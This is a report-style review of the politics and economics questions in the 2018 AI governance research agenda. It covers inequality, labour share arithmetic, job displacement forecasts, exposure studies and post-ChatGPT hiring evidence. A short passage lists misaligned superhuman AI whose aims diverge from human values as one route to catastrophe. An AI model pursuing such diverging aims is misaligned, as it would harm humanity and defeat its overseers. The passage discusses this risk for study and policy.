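# Political Economy and Transition Questions in the 2018 AI Governance Research Agenda

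## The 2018 agenda and its questions about politics and transition

*AI Governance: A Research Agenda* is a 53-page survey of open questions about how societies should manage artificial intelligence (AI). Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at the University of Oxford, wrote the first draft in July 2017 and published version 1.0 on 27 August 2018. He directed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then a small unit of the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded. Dafoe wrote most of the text, with substantial help from colleagues on some portions, and he thanks many people, including Bostrom and Ben Garfinkel, who now directs GovAI. Much of the agenda concerns technical progress, safety and military rivalry. The rest covers how AI would affect work, wealth, surveillance and democratic government, who would collect the profits, and what institutions people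 would build if they managed to cooperate.

### Purpose and audience

Dafoe wrote for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritize extreme stakes, many of them in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited resources. That readership explains the emphasis on extreme risks. He argues that risks need attention earlier than opportunities, that markets are less likely to deal with them, and that many people mind a loss more than a missed gain. He adds that the emphasis does not imply that extreme outcomes are likely.

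In the preface, Dafoe tells readers not to expect "strong advice about what work to prioritize" and says that some topics lie outside his expertise. He advises researchers to weigh how important, tractable and neglected a question is, and whether they have the skills for it; otherwise, they should start with whatever interests them. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, published as Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he called the draft a "research landscape document" and declined to name the most urgent problem. He thought the field was too unsure which problems were the core ones, so it should match people to problems rather than direct everyone to the same one. When the agenda came out, he described it in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Artificial Intelligence* (2018) as an attempt to lay out the issues that people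 *could* be working on.

GovAI could not have carried out such a program itself. According to its annual report (GovAI 2018), it had five full-time researchers and worked in a field it described as "in its infancy". The report summarizes nine works besides the agenda, including a study of malicious uses of AI, an account of China's AI strategy, a survey of AI experts and a paper on the balance between attack and defense in war. None of the nine is mainly about jobs or redistribution.

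GovAI has been accused of later narrowing its interests toward near-term policy. Comparing the 2018 agenda with a recent annual report almost guarantees that finding, because the agenda surveys a whole field and the report covers one institute's work for a year. The annual report for 2025 (GovAI, 2026) lists work on companies' risk management, threat modeling, US policy, the economics of AI, regulatory design and AI agents. Compared with GovAI's own work in 2018, that list has more on labor markets and less on what a good long-run order would look like, which Bostrom, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn had addressed in a 2018 paper on policy for superintelligent AI.

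### Terms and clusters

Dafoe uses "AI governance" to name both a field and a problem. The field studies "how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems". The problem is to devise global norms, policies and institutions under which people develop and use such systems for the good. Governance concerns the institutions and settings in which engineers build AI and others use it, while AI safety concerns how engineers build it. Dafoe told the Future of Life Institute that governance also includes public opinion, informal norms and unintended policies, and that regulation is a very small part of it. He kept the definition in a later essay, *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020).

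"Advanced AI" means systems substantially more capable and more dangerous than those of 2018. The definition requires no particular degree of generality, and the systems of 2026 easily meet it. At the start of 2026, Garfinkel wrote in GovAI's report that the most impressive systems at the institute's founding were "more or less toys".

"Transformative AI" is the more contestable term. Dafoe defines it as "advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power", and a footnote places it between the mundane reorganization of an industry and a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. He concedes that a middling threshold may draw attention away from the largest impacts, but he accepts this because large changes can start small. Few people would have seen a revolution in the first domesticated plants or the first steam engines. Some later writers set a far higher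 threshold. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reserves the term for AI that lets machines outperform humans at every economically valuable task. Two works on "transformative AI" can therefore be about quite different futures.

The agenda divides the field into three clusters, which Dafoe explains by analogy with building a city:

- The technical landscape corresponds to the price and strength of steel. It covers what AI could do, how soon, and how hard it is to make safe.
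- AI politics corresponds to the rival aims of developers, residents and businesses, the ways they might harm one another, and how they might cooperate. It covers firms, governments, publics and researchers.
- AI ideal governance corresponds to the master plan. It asks what people would cooperate to build if they could cooperate well enough.

The agenda gives about 19 pages to the technical landscape, 14 to politics and four to ideal governance. These clusters also changed over time. In slides for an earlier talk, *Governing the AI Revolution*, the third cluster had no section on positive visions. A later set, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, which was online by 2019, has a fourth cluster called "Policy", for turning long-term goals into near-term actions. The later slides therefore added near-term policy to the long-term questions within about a year of the agenda.

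### Four sources of catastrophe

Dafoe lists four ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe.

1. Robust totalitarianism: lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors could shift power from publics to elites and leaders, and leave democracies open to capture.
2. Great-power war, possibly nuclear: AI could create first-strike advantages, upset the balance of power, or speed up a crisis beyond what humans can manage.
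3. Misaligned AI: developers could build broadly superhuman systems whose aims do not fully match human values, with human extinction as one possible result.
4. Value erosion: even if humanity escapes the other three, competition could repeatedly force each actor to choose between what it ultimately cares about and the power and wealth it needs to keep up.

Robust totalitarianism and value erosion are political-economic risks. The harm in robust totalitarianism comes from a change in who holds power over whom, while value erosion results from the terms on which firms and states compete. Neither requires an AI system to escape human control, and robust totalitarianism may not require much progress in AI. Dafoe told Wiblin that the technology of 2017, given more data, sensors and computing power, could already produce mass unemployment, global oligopolies, and surveillance and robotic repression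 on a scale he considered extreme.

The division is blurred because Dafoe thinks misalignment is much more likely if labs and countries are racing, which makes it partly a political problem as well. He treats all four risks as externalities, meaning harms that fall on people other than those who cause them, and he calls good institutions "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with them. He offers little argument for this strong claim, but it explains why an agenda about catastrophic risk includes pages on taxes and elections. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) repeats the full list of four risks, including the political ones.

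### The questions on politics and ideal governance

The argument that AI will affect politics rests largely on the idea that it is a general purpose technology, one that, like electricity, is used in many processes and leads to further inventions in each. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Dafoe called AI perhaps the quintessential example. He also said it differs from earlier general purpose technologies because it does cognitive work, which people increasingly do for a living, so it can replace them as well as help them.

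Section 6 of the agenda deals with international security. The sections on domestic politics, the world economy and ideal governance pose the following questions.

| Section | Subject | What Dafoe asks |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Forms of government | How will AI change control over wealth, surveillance, repression, persuasion, personal advice and collective action, and will governments stay liberal and democratic? |
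| 4.2 | Inequality, job displacement, redistribution | How far will AI displace workers and widen inequality, what will publics then demand, and what remedies exist? |
| 4.3 | Public opinion and regulation | Which events could turn the public against AI, and could the reaction produce bad policy? |
| 5 | International political economy | Will a few firms capture most of the value, will states back national champions, and could a global tax system stop countries from undercutting one another? |
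| 7 | Values and principles | What do different groups want from AI, and on which principles could they agree? |
| 8 | Institutions and mechanisms | Which institutions could keep the world safe from AI without sliding into tyranny? |
| 9 | Positive visions | How can one convey the benefits of cooperation simply enough to motivate it? |

The agenda covers some of these topics in much more depth than others. On surveillance, Dafoe sketches a mechanism and a possible technical remedy. On how inequality affects government, he notes that a large literature exists and recommends reviewing it. The section on positive visions fills less than a page, and its only footnote reads "Paretotopia?"

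### How the agenda ranks its questions

For all his reluctance to set priorities, Dafoe makes three remarks that amount to a partial ranking.

The introduction to section 4 ends by saying that questions of domestic and mass politics are "generally less relevant to short timelines", for instance if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across the board, arrives within ten years. Dafoe gives no reason. Presumably he thought that tax systems, parties and constitutions change too slowly for research on them to help in time. That reasoning applies better to jobs and inequality than to surveillance and repression. Robust totalitarianism comes first in his list of catastrophic risks, and it fits most naturally in section 4.1. One reason he gives there for studying forms of government is that they shape the character of the main players in AI, such as the US and Chinese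 governments. If AGI were close, the character of those governments would matter at least as much, although researchers would have less time to influence it.

How much the remark lowers the priority of domestic politics depends on how likely short timelines are, and Dafoe's ten years end in 2028. The agenda cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave about a 10% chance of machines being better than humans at all tasks within a decade, and about 25% within two. By those estimates, section 4 would probably remain fully relevant. But the answers varied with the question. The slides for *Governing the AI Revolution* show that a separate group, asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, thought even a 10% chance was 50 years away. Dafoe also warned against treating the forecasts as especially reliable.

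His second remark, about section 5, is that research on international political economy matters most in scenarios where AI does not yet confer a strategic military benefit. Once it does, security will probably dominate economic considerations, or at least heavily shape them. He qualifies this by noting that many of the economic insights also apply to security. But section 6 treats strategic military consequences as plausible in the near and medium term, which suggests he thought security might soon outweigh economics.

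The 2018 agenda describes ideal governance as the least developed cluster, both in the agenda itself and among people working on AI governance. But it calls the findings crucial for advising firms and countries, partly because good principles are easier to adopt while the stakes are low. For example, people may agree to share future wealth before anyone knows who will own it.

According to the remarks on sections 4 and 5, the value of studying the political transition depends on AI following a fairly slow and largely civilian path. A researcher who came to expect AGI within a few years, or an early military contest, could therefore drop many of the transition questions and still follow the agenda's advice, but the remark on ideal governance offers no similar grounds for dropping that work.

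### Judging what became of a question

This report uses four verdicts to describe what later happened to the agenda's questions. A question was *pursued* if GovAI, or people working with it, studied it in roughly the scope Dafoe gave it. It was *pursued in narrower form* if they kept only part of it, such as the part about current systems or a single country. It was *taken up by others* if the substantial work came from outside GovAI. It was *left* if neither GovAI nor anyone else did sustained work on it. Many questions have several parts, which can receive different verdicts.

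The last verdict needs the most evidence, because a topic's absence from GovAI's reports shows only what one institute chose to work on. Two relevant papers are not among those reports. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets out nine "Grand Challenges", including income distribution, decision-making power, geoeconomics and the dynamics of the transition. These overlap heavily with sections 4 and 5. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* examines how various proposals would affect inequality, in scenarios ranging from AI as a mere tool to the automation of all essential tasks.

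Other parts of the field did narrow their focus. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists about 400 research questions but organizes them around geopolitical scenarios and avoiding catastrophe. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites Dafoe's three clusters as an attempt at comprehensive coverage but limits itself to technical problems.

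Work by others does not show that the agenda inspired it, either. Anton Korinek, who co-wrote the 2025 economics agenda, had already written with Joseph Stiglitz on AI and income distribution in 2017, and Dafoe cites that paper. In May 2018, Dafoe told Wiblin that economists such as Daron Acemoglu and Charles Jones were taking transformative AI seriously, while political scientists found the subject interesting but awkward to study with their methods. His own advice about comparative advantage gave an institute with five researchers some reason to leave wage modeling to the economists.

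## Job displacement, labor's share of income and inequality

Section 4.2 of the agenda is little more than a page long, and it opens with a forecast: AI "seems very likely to increase inequality between people". Dafoe supports the forecast with a chain of claims:

1. Digital products cost almost nothing to copy, which favors a few winners, and AI lets firms digitize many more products.
2. AI will displace middle-class jobs, and the jobs that replace them pay less.
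3. The labor share, which is the part of national income that goes to workers instead of owners of capital, is already falling, and AI will probably make it fall further. With human-level AI it should keep shrinking.
4. People own capital more unequally than they earn wages, so a shift of income from wages to capital raises inequality.

Dafoe cites forecasts for the loss of jobs and economic studies for the fall in the labor share. He cites no source for the unequal ownership of capital, though few economists would dispute it. The conclusion could hold even if some of these claims are false. Cheap copying can increase profits without anyone losing a job, and displacement can push people into worse jobs even if the labor share does not change.

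The argument involves exposure, displacement, unemployment and inequality, which are easy to confuse. Suppose an agency employs 100 translators, and AI could do or speed up 60% of their tasks. Their exposure is 60%. If the agency then dismisses 20 translators, AI has displaced them. If 15 of the 20 find other work, unemployment rises by only five. If those 15 earn less than before while the agency's owner earns more, inequality rises as well. With the same exposure, the agency could instead cut its prices, win new customers and keep all 100 translators.

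### Cheap copies and middle-class jobs

One firm tends to dominate a market when size improves the product, as when each new member makes a social network more useful to the others. Dafoe's examples are Google in search, Facebook in social networking and Amazon in online marketplaces. Amazon is the weakest example because it had large rivals in 2018, such as Alibaba and eBay. Low copying costs alone do not produce a single winner. Novels and mobile games cost almost nothing to copy, but thousands of them sell side by side because tastes differ.

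AI services fit the argument less well than ordinary software because providers must pay for the computing power that a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, uses for every answer. But training a leading model is so expensive that few firms can attempt it, which also favors concentration. A dominant firm that charges low prices can still raise the real incomes of people who own none of its shares.

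The claim that replacement jobs pay less fits the decades before the agenda better than the years around it. According to a research review published by Brookings, low-skill and high-skill jobs in the US grew faster than mid-skill jobs in the 1990s and 2000s, so many people who lost a mid-skill job had to look for lower-skill work. Between 2016 and 2022, high-skill jobs grew faster than both other groups, so the trend Dafoe projected forward was already changing when he wrote. LLMs have since put professional and office work at risk too, including many jobs with above-average pay. If those workers' wages fall relative to other workers', wages could become more equal even while capital's share of income rises.

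### The arithmetic of a falling labor share

An invented example shows how the labor share affects inequality. Suppose the best-off tenth of the population receives 30% of all labor income and 70% of all capital income. If *s* is the labor share, the top tenth's share of total income is

0.3*s* + 0.7(1 − *s*) = 0.7 − 0.4*s*.

If the top tenth receives 30% of labor income and 70% of capital income, then with a labor share of 60% it receives 46% of national income (18% through work and 28% through capital). If the labor share falls to 40%, it receives 54% (12% through work and 42% through capital). Each ten-point fall in the labor share moves four points of national income to the top tenth, because its share of capital income is 40 points higher than its share of labor income. The effect is larger where capital ownership is more unequal.

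More equal wages would offset only part of this. Suppose AI lowered the pay of the best-paid workers enough that the top tenth's share of labor income fell from 30% to 20%. With a labor share of 40%, the top tenth would still receive 50% of all income, up from 46%.

Inequality can rise without making anyone poorer. Suppose national income grows from 100 to 150 while the labor share falls from 60% to 40%, and the bottom nine-tenths of the population receive 70% of labor income and 30% of capital income throughout. Their total income rises from 54 to 69, but their income from work stays at 42, so the whole gain comes from the capital they own. Those who live entirely on their pay would, on average, gain nothing, even though the economy had grown by half.

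If capital ownership were broad enough, a fall in the labor share would not increase inequality. If the top tenth received only 30% of capital income, the same as its part of labor income, it would have 30% of all income whatever happened to the labor share. A smaller change in ownership could also offset a falling labor share. For example, if the top tenth's part of capital income fell from 70% to 50% while the labor share fell from 60% to 40%, its part of all income would drop from 46% to 42%. Pension savings, employee shareholding and public investment funds could all broaden ownership. The agenda's claim that a rising capital share will increase inequality therefore holds only as long as ownership stays about as unequal as it is.

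### When innovation leaves workers worse off

In their 2017 paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz asked when an innovation that raises output can still harm workers. Dafoe cites them on cheap copying, but their paper is more useful on displacement.

In one of their models, a machine is a perfect substitute for a worker. Adding one machine raises output by about one worker's wage, which goes to the machine's owner. The combined income of workers and owners of other capital stays about the same, but the split between them changes. Labor is now more plentiful relative to buildings and equipment, so wages fall and the return on that capital rises. For a small addition of machines, workers lose exactly as much as those capital owners gain.

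For example, in an economy whose output is the square root of capital times labor, 100 units of capital and 100 workers produce an output of 100, of which workers receive 50. If the economy adds 21 machines that each do one worker's job, output rises by 10% to 110. The human workers all remain employed, but their wages fall by 9%, which reduces their total income to about 45.5. The owners of the machines receive 9.5, and the owners of other capital receive 55.

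In this example, the owners gain 14.5 and the workers lose 4.5, so the owners could compensate the workers and still gain. Korinek and Stiglitz show that innovation can benefit everyone if people can insure themselves in advance against losing from it, or if governments can redistribute at little cost. Hardly anyone can buy insurance against their profession becoming obsolete, so redistribution is the remaining option.

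The result also depends on how quickly capital grows. If the higher return leads people to invest until there are 121 units of capital, the wage recovers to its old level, but workers gain nothing from the economy's 21% growth. Wages may not recover if production depends on something in fixed supply, such as land.

In the simple model, wages fall until everyone has work, so Korinek and Stiglitz give two further explanations for unemployment. Employers may pay more than the market-clearing wage because better-paid workers put in more effort, and then fewer people find jobs. Or machines may eliminate jobs faster than people can find new ones, in which case unemployment is temporary but may last as long as innovation continues.

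### Superstar firms

The labor share can also fall without machines replacing workers. In *Concentrating on the Fall of the Labor Share* (2017), which Dafoe cites, David Autor, David Dorn, Lawrence Katz and colleagues argue that globalization and new technology let customers find the best supplier more easily, so sales shift to the most productive firm in each industry. These "superstar" firms earn high profits relative to their wage bills, partly because they spread fixed costs, such as head offices and product design, over far more sales.

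If a traditional firm pays 70% of its income in wages, a superstar firm pays 40%, and each has half the market, the industry's labor share is 55%. If the superstar firm grows to 80% of the market, the labor share falls to 46%, though neither firm has changed how it divides its income.

Autor and colleagues tested this with US census data going back to 1982. The labor share fell most in the industries where sales became most concentrated, and most of the fall came from business moving between firms, as in the example. This is good evidence for the mechanism but weak evidence about AI, because the data end before firms used modern AI on any scale. It is also hard to tell from such correlations whether the leading firms grew because they were better or because regulators let them buy or exclude their rivals. Dafoe hedges here, writing that AI is generating superstar firms "or is at least associated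 with" them. Market concentration also gives firms political power, regardless of its effect on wages.

A second paper that Dafoe cites on the labor share complicates his argument. In *Is Automation Labor-Displacing?* (2018), David Autor and Anna Salomons studied about four decades of data on industries in rich countries. When an industry's productivity rose, it employed fewer people and paid out a smaller share of its income in wages. Growth in other industries made up for the lost jobs but not for the fall in the labor share. If AI follows the same pattern, income could shift toward capital while total employment does not fall, and the unemployment rate would be a poor guide to Dafoe's concern.

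### The forecasts of the 2010s

For the displacement of jobs, Dafoe relied on three prominent forecasts, which are now mainly of historical interest.

| Forecast | What it classified | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne (2013, journal version 2017) | 702 US occupations | 47% of US employment at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two |
| Nedelkoska and Quintini, for the OECD (2018) | Jobs of individual workers in 32 countries | 14% of jobs highly automatable, and another 32% likely to change substantially |
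| McKinsey (2017) | Work activities in 46 countries | About half of working time technically automatable, but only 15% automated by 2030 in the middle scenario |

The gap between 47% and 14% comes mostly from what the researchers classified. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne asked machine-learning researchers to judge whether computers could take over 70 occupations, then trained a statistical model to extend those judgments to the rest. This treats everyone in an occupation alike. Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini used a survey in which people described their own work, and found that many people in supposedly automatable occupations spent time on tasks that were hard to automate, such as advising or persuading others. Both pairs counted a job as high-risk if its estimated probability of automation was above 70%, so modest differences in method could move millions of jobs into or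 out of that category.

McKinsey's analysts also estimated how fast firms would adopt what was technically possible, given its cost, local wages and regulation. Their estimates of the share of working time automated by 2030 ranged from almost zero to 30%. None of the three forecasts was of unemployment, since new jobs might replace the old ones, but much of the press treated the 47% figure as an unemployment forecast.

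The forecasts also misjudged who was at risk. Frey and Osborne treated creative and social intelligence as barriers to automation and found the greatest risk in occupations that pay little and require little education. LLMs are good at writing, programming and analysis, and the occupations most exposed to them tend to be better paid.

### Exposure research at GovAI

GovAI has contributed to this subject mainly by measuring how exposed occupations are to AI. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and colleagues (2023) assessed whether an LLM could cut the time needed for each task in each US occupation by at least half without lowering quality. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) lists GovAI, where Manning works, among the institutions behind the study, along with OpenAI and Wharton.

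Eloundou and colleagues sorted the tasks into three groups: those an LLM could speed up directly, those it could speed up with additional software, and those it could not speed up. People and GPT-4, an LLM from OpenAI, both did the sorting. The result depends heavily on the software. With a simple chat interface, under 2% of jobs had more than half of their tasks exposed. With current and likely future software, just over 46% did.

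Exposure estimates describe tasks and do not distinguish a tool that replaces a worker from one that helps her. Tawil treats these estimates as an upper bound on automation, but they can only bound what one generation of models could do. There are also now many competing measures, so a finding about "exposed" workers may depend on the measure used. Clerical and office administration jobs, for example, rank high on several measures of potential exposure but low on measures of how much people already use AI, according to the Brookings review.

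In 2025 Manning and others extended the method to firms. They found that LLMs could speed up 17% of tasks directly and 47% with partial software integration. The difference helps explain why effects might arrive slowly, since connecting a model to a firm's records and procedures takes much longer than buying a chatbot subscription.

Manning also worked on a randomized trial of whether exposure leads to real gains in legal work. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues gave 127 law students six realistic assignments, such as drafting a persuasive letter or analyzing a complaint. Each student did some of the work without AI, some with OpenAI's o1-preview model and some with Vincent AI, a legal tool that looks up sources before answering. On most of the tasks, productivity rose by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and by 38% to 115% with Vincent. The quality of the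 work often improved too. However, work done with o1-preview contained more invented material, while work done with Vincent contained about as little as work done without AI.

A trial like this measures what one person can do in an hour, which doesn't by itself show how many people a firm will hire. If lawyers do twice as much in the same time, the number of jobs depends on how much more legal work clients buy when it becomes cheaper. Tawil doubts that companies would become twice as litigious if legal services cost half as much. The students in the trial were about to enter the profession, where junior lawyers do much of the drafting that AI speeds up.

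Manning addressed inequality directly in a Brookings article, *AI's Impact on Income Inequality in the US* (2024), arguing that AI can narrow the gap between good and poor customer service agents while widening the gap between agents and executives, or between workers and shareholders. Several experiments had found that AI helps the weaker performers in a job most, and Manning cautioned against concluding from this, as some commentators had, that it would make incomes more equal. The article comes closest to the question in section 4.2, though it is only one article alongside a larger body of work on exposure.

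The agenda asked researchers to "measure, understand, and project trends in employment displacement and inequality". GovAI *pursued in narrower form* the work on displacement, focusing on the tasks of US workers and the abilities of current models. It has since moved toward asking which workers could cope with losing a job. Economists elsewhere *took up* the study of actual employment and the labor share.

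### Employment since ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mainly using the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, and compares workers of different ages.

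Employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as much as in less exposed ones. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

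The researchers found that firms were hiring fewer of these young workers, while departures fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere. The 19% therefore does not mean that AI put a fifth of them out of a job. Base pay hardly diverged, although the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations using Anthropic's data on whether people ask Claude to do a task for them or to help them with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly delegate tasks, but showed no such pattern where users mostly collaborate with Claude. This is the paper's best evidence that AI is part of the cause, since a general downturn in office work would not obviously divide occupations this way.

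The researchers themselves raise many of the reasons for doubt. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and the pandemic disrupted education. When they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations falls from 18 percentage points to nine. When they also control for interest rates and remote work, the gap is no longer statistically significant. They argue that controlling for education may remove part of the real effect, because LLMs are best at the kind of knowledge people learn from books. That is reasonable, but it means the data cannot separate the effect of AI from other problems in the job market for graduates.

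Timing is another difficulty, because exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and began to lose ground before ChatGPT existed. The researchers estimate that the relative position of young workers in the most exposed occupations has fallen by about 30 points since its mid-2020 peak. About 13 of those points reversed the boom, but the other 17 took it below its 2018 and 2019 level, which a return to normal does not explain.

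The effect is also much weaker in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by 13 points in the ADP data but by only two in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The survey figure was compatible with no change. ADP's clients are larger than average, so the payroll data may overstate the national effect.

Other American studies disagree with one another. The Brookings review cites Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag, who found that unemployment rose less for workers in more exposed occupations. It also cites Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, who found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT, and who blame rising interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that their result barely changed when they controlled for interest rates. By contrast with the studies Brookings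 cites, a policy brief from the Stanford research institute SIEPR reports that several teams have found weaker hiring of young, exposed workers in the United States and Britain.

The French evidence resembles the American payroll data. In October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI*, a post for the Banque de France, that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI could do or assist with the tasks. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. The number of people at work has not visibly fallen, however. Fewer contracts are ending as well, and firms that use AI intensively do not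 differ significantly from others in total employment.

Remote work makes it hard to isolate AI's effect on junior hiring in France, as it does in the United States. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026), an article on the 28% fall in junior hiring for office jobs, points out that jobs people can do from home are also easier to automate. But firms might be reluctant to train beginners remotely even if AI did not exist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after allowing for remote work, while Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, find that most of the link with AI may reflect working from home.

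The clearest contrast comes from Canada, where a Statistics Canada study published in November 2026 found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), an earlier study for the agency, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. It could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic, rapid population change and trade disputes with the United States.

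Economists at the Bank of Canada found a pattern closer to the American one. The risk of unemployment has risen since 2019 for workers in highly exposed occupations, because those who are out of work have more trouble finding a job. The rate at which people lose or leave jobs has stayed about the same in more and less exposed occupations.

In all three countries, the weakness is in hiring, and researchers disagree about whether occupations exposed to AI have suffered more than others. Weak hiring hurts people starting a career, but most existing workers have kept their jobs. Hiring fewer beginners now could also lead to a shortage of experienced staff later, though researchers can't yet measure that effect in any of these studies.

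### What the data cannot show about mass unemployment

None of this evidence shows that AI has caused mass unemployment, and most of it could not detect the early stages well. Payroll records cover people who have jobs, so they do not show whether a 23-year-old whom a software firm did not hire is unemployed, studying or working in a shop. Comparisons between occupations would miss the effect if AI reduced hiring everywhere by the same amount, because the gap between more and less exposed workers would not change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow only firms that survived the whole period, so the 6% employment growth they report is probably higher than the growth across all firms.

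Economists at the French Treasury, DG Trésor, conclude that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms have adopted it only modestly. They add that some employers blame AI for redundancies they made for other reasons. The Brookings review also warns that employers have an incentive to do this, since blaming AI sounds better than admitting they hired too many people after the pandemic. In Canada, almost 90% of the firms that adopted AI report no change in employment, according to Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*.

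Genre and Parpais describe a survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. Firms expected it to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years, and to raise productivity without significantly lowering their prices. If the firms are right, most of the gains will go to profits or the pay of the remaining staff rather than to customers.

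Income data are consistent with the direction Dafoe predicted. US employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income from production, in the third quarter of 2026. That puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, the International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The figure excludes self-employment earnings, so it is lower than most estimates of the labor share.

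AI doesn't account for the whole decline, since the US labor share had been drifting down since about 2000, long before LLMs. AI may now be adding to the fall, but it could do so without displacing anyone, for example by raising the profits of companies that sell chips and computing power to AI developers. The labor share also doesn't show who receives the labor income or the capital income. Executives' salaries count as labor income, for example, and a retired teacher's pension fund collects capital income.

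### Three views of what comes next

Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in April 2026, sorts forecasts about AI and work into three camps, which he calls the alarmed, the patient and the excited.

People alarmed about AI expect it to replace a large part of white-collar labor within roughly a decade. This would require AI to become able to do the great majority of white-collar tasks, employers to adopt it quickly, and the economy to fail to create enough new jobs. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Those who are alarmed consider earlier technologies a poor guide because those spread over decades and left people with obvious things to do, such as operating the machines, while AI affects many professions at once and keeps improving at the tasks to which displaced workers might move.

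Patient observers expect similar changes to take several decades. They point to AI's limits, its unreliability and how slowly organizations change. It took more than 40 years to reorganize factories around electricity. Even a system that is right 99% of the time may save little labor if someone has to check all its work to find the errors.

The argument based on what AI cannot do has weakened quickly. Tawil cites the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on paid freelance projects. In March 2026, the best system matched professional quality on about 4% of them. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The case for patience now rests mainly on the difficulty of reorganizing work. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whose essay on AI as a "normal technology" gave advocates of patience their slogan, made this case with Rishi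 Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think people and institutions will set the pace of change.

Optimists believe that AI will create more work than it eliminates. Workers may spend more time on the tasks that AI cannot do, as office workers did after spreadsheets arrived. Cheaper services may attract enough new customers to keep everyone busy, and AI may make new kinds of business possible. Some optimists, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, trust markets to bring this about, while others, such as David Autor, argue that the right policies could achieve it. Their argument is strongest for services that people would buy much more of at a lower price, such as healthcare or software. Agriculture is a counterexample, because farms became far more productive but people could eat only so much more, so most farm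 jobs disappeared.

Tawil traces the disagreement to different expectations about how fast AI will improve and spread, and how many jobs it will create. Different camps could also be right at different times, for instance if adoption was slow until a technical breakthrough led to rapid displacement. He recommends better data and trials of wage insurance whichever camp is right.

The debate is about whether people will have jobs, but Dafoe's worry about inequality could come true even if those excited about AI are right that people will have them. They expect the income that AI generates to be spent on work that people prefer other people to do, such as hospitality, therapy, personal training and crafts. If most of that income first goes to the owners of AI companies and the firms that use their products, nearly everyone could be employed, many of them serving the owners, while labor's share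 of income continued to fall.

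## Surveillance, repression and the power of citizens

People who own powerful AI systems could gain political power as well as income. In section 4.1 of the agenda, Dafoe asks how AI will affect forms of government, especially how liberal and democratic they are. He names six factors that AI could change.

| Factor | What AI could change | Who would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Control of wealth | More income and assets go to those who own AI systems | Elites, companies and governments |
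| Surveillance | Searches, emails, phone locations and faces reveal what people do and intend | Mostly governments, but also citizens if it exposes officials |
| Repression | States can map and disrupt opposition groups, and use weapons that need no soldiers | Governments, especially their leaders |
| Persuasion | Effective, tailored messages become cheap | Mostly governments |
| Personal advisors | People can follow politics with little effort | Citizens |
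| Collective action | Scattered people who share a view can find each other and coordinate | Citizens |

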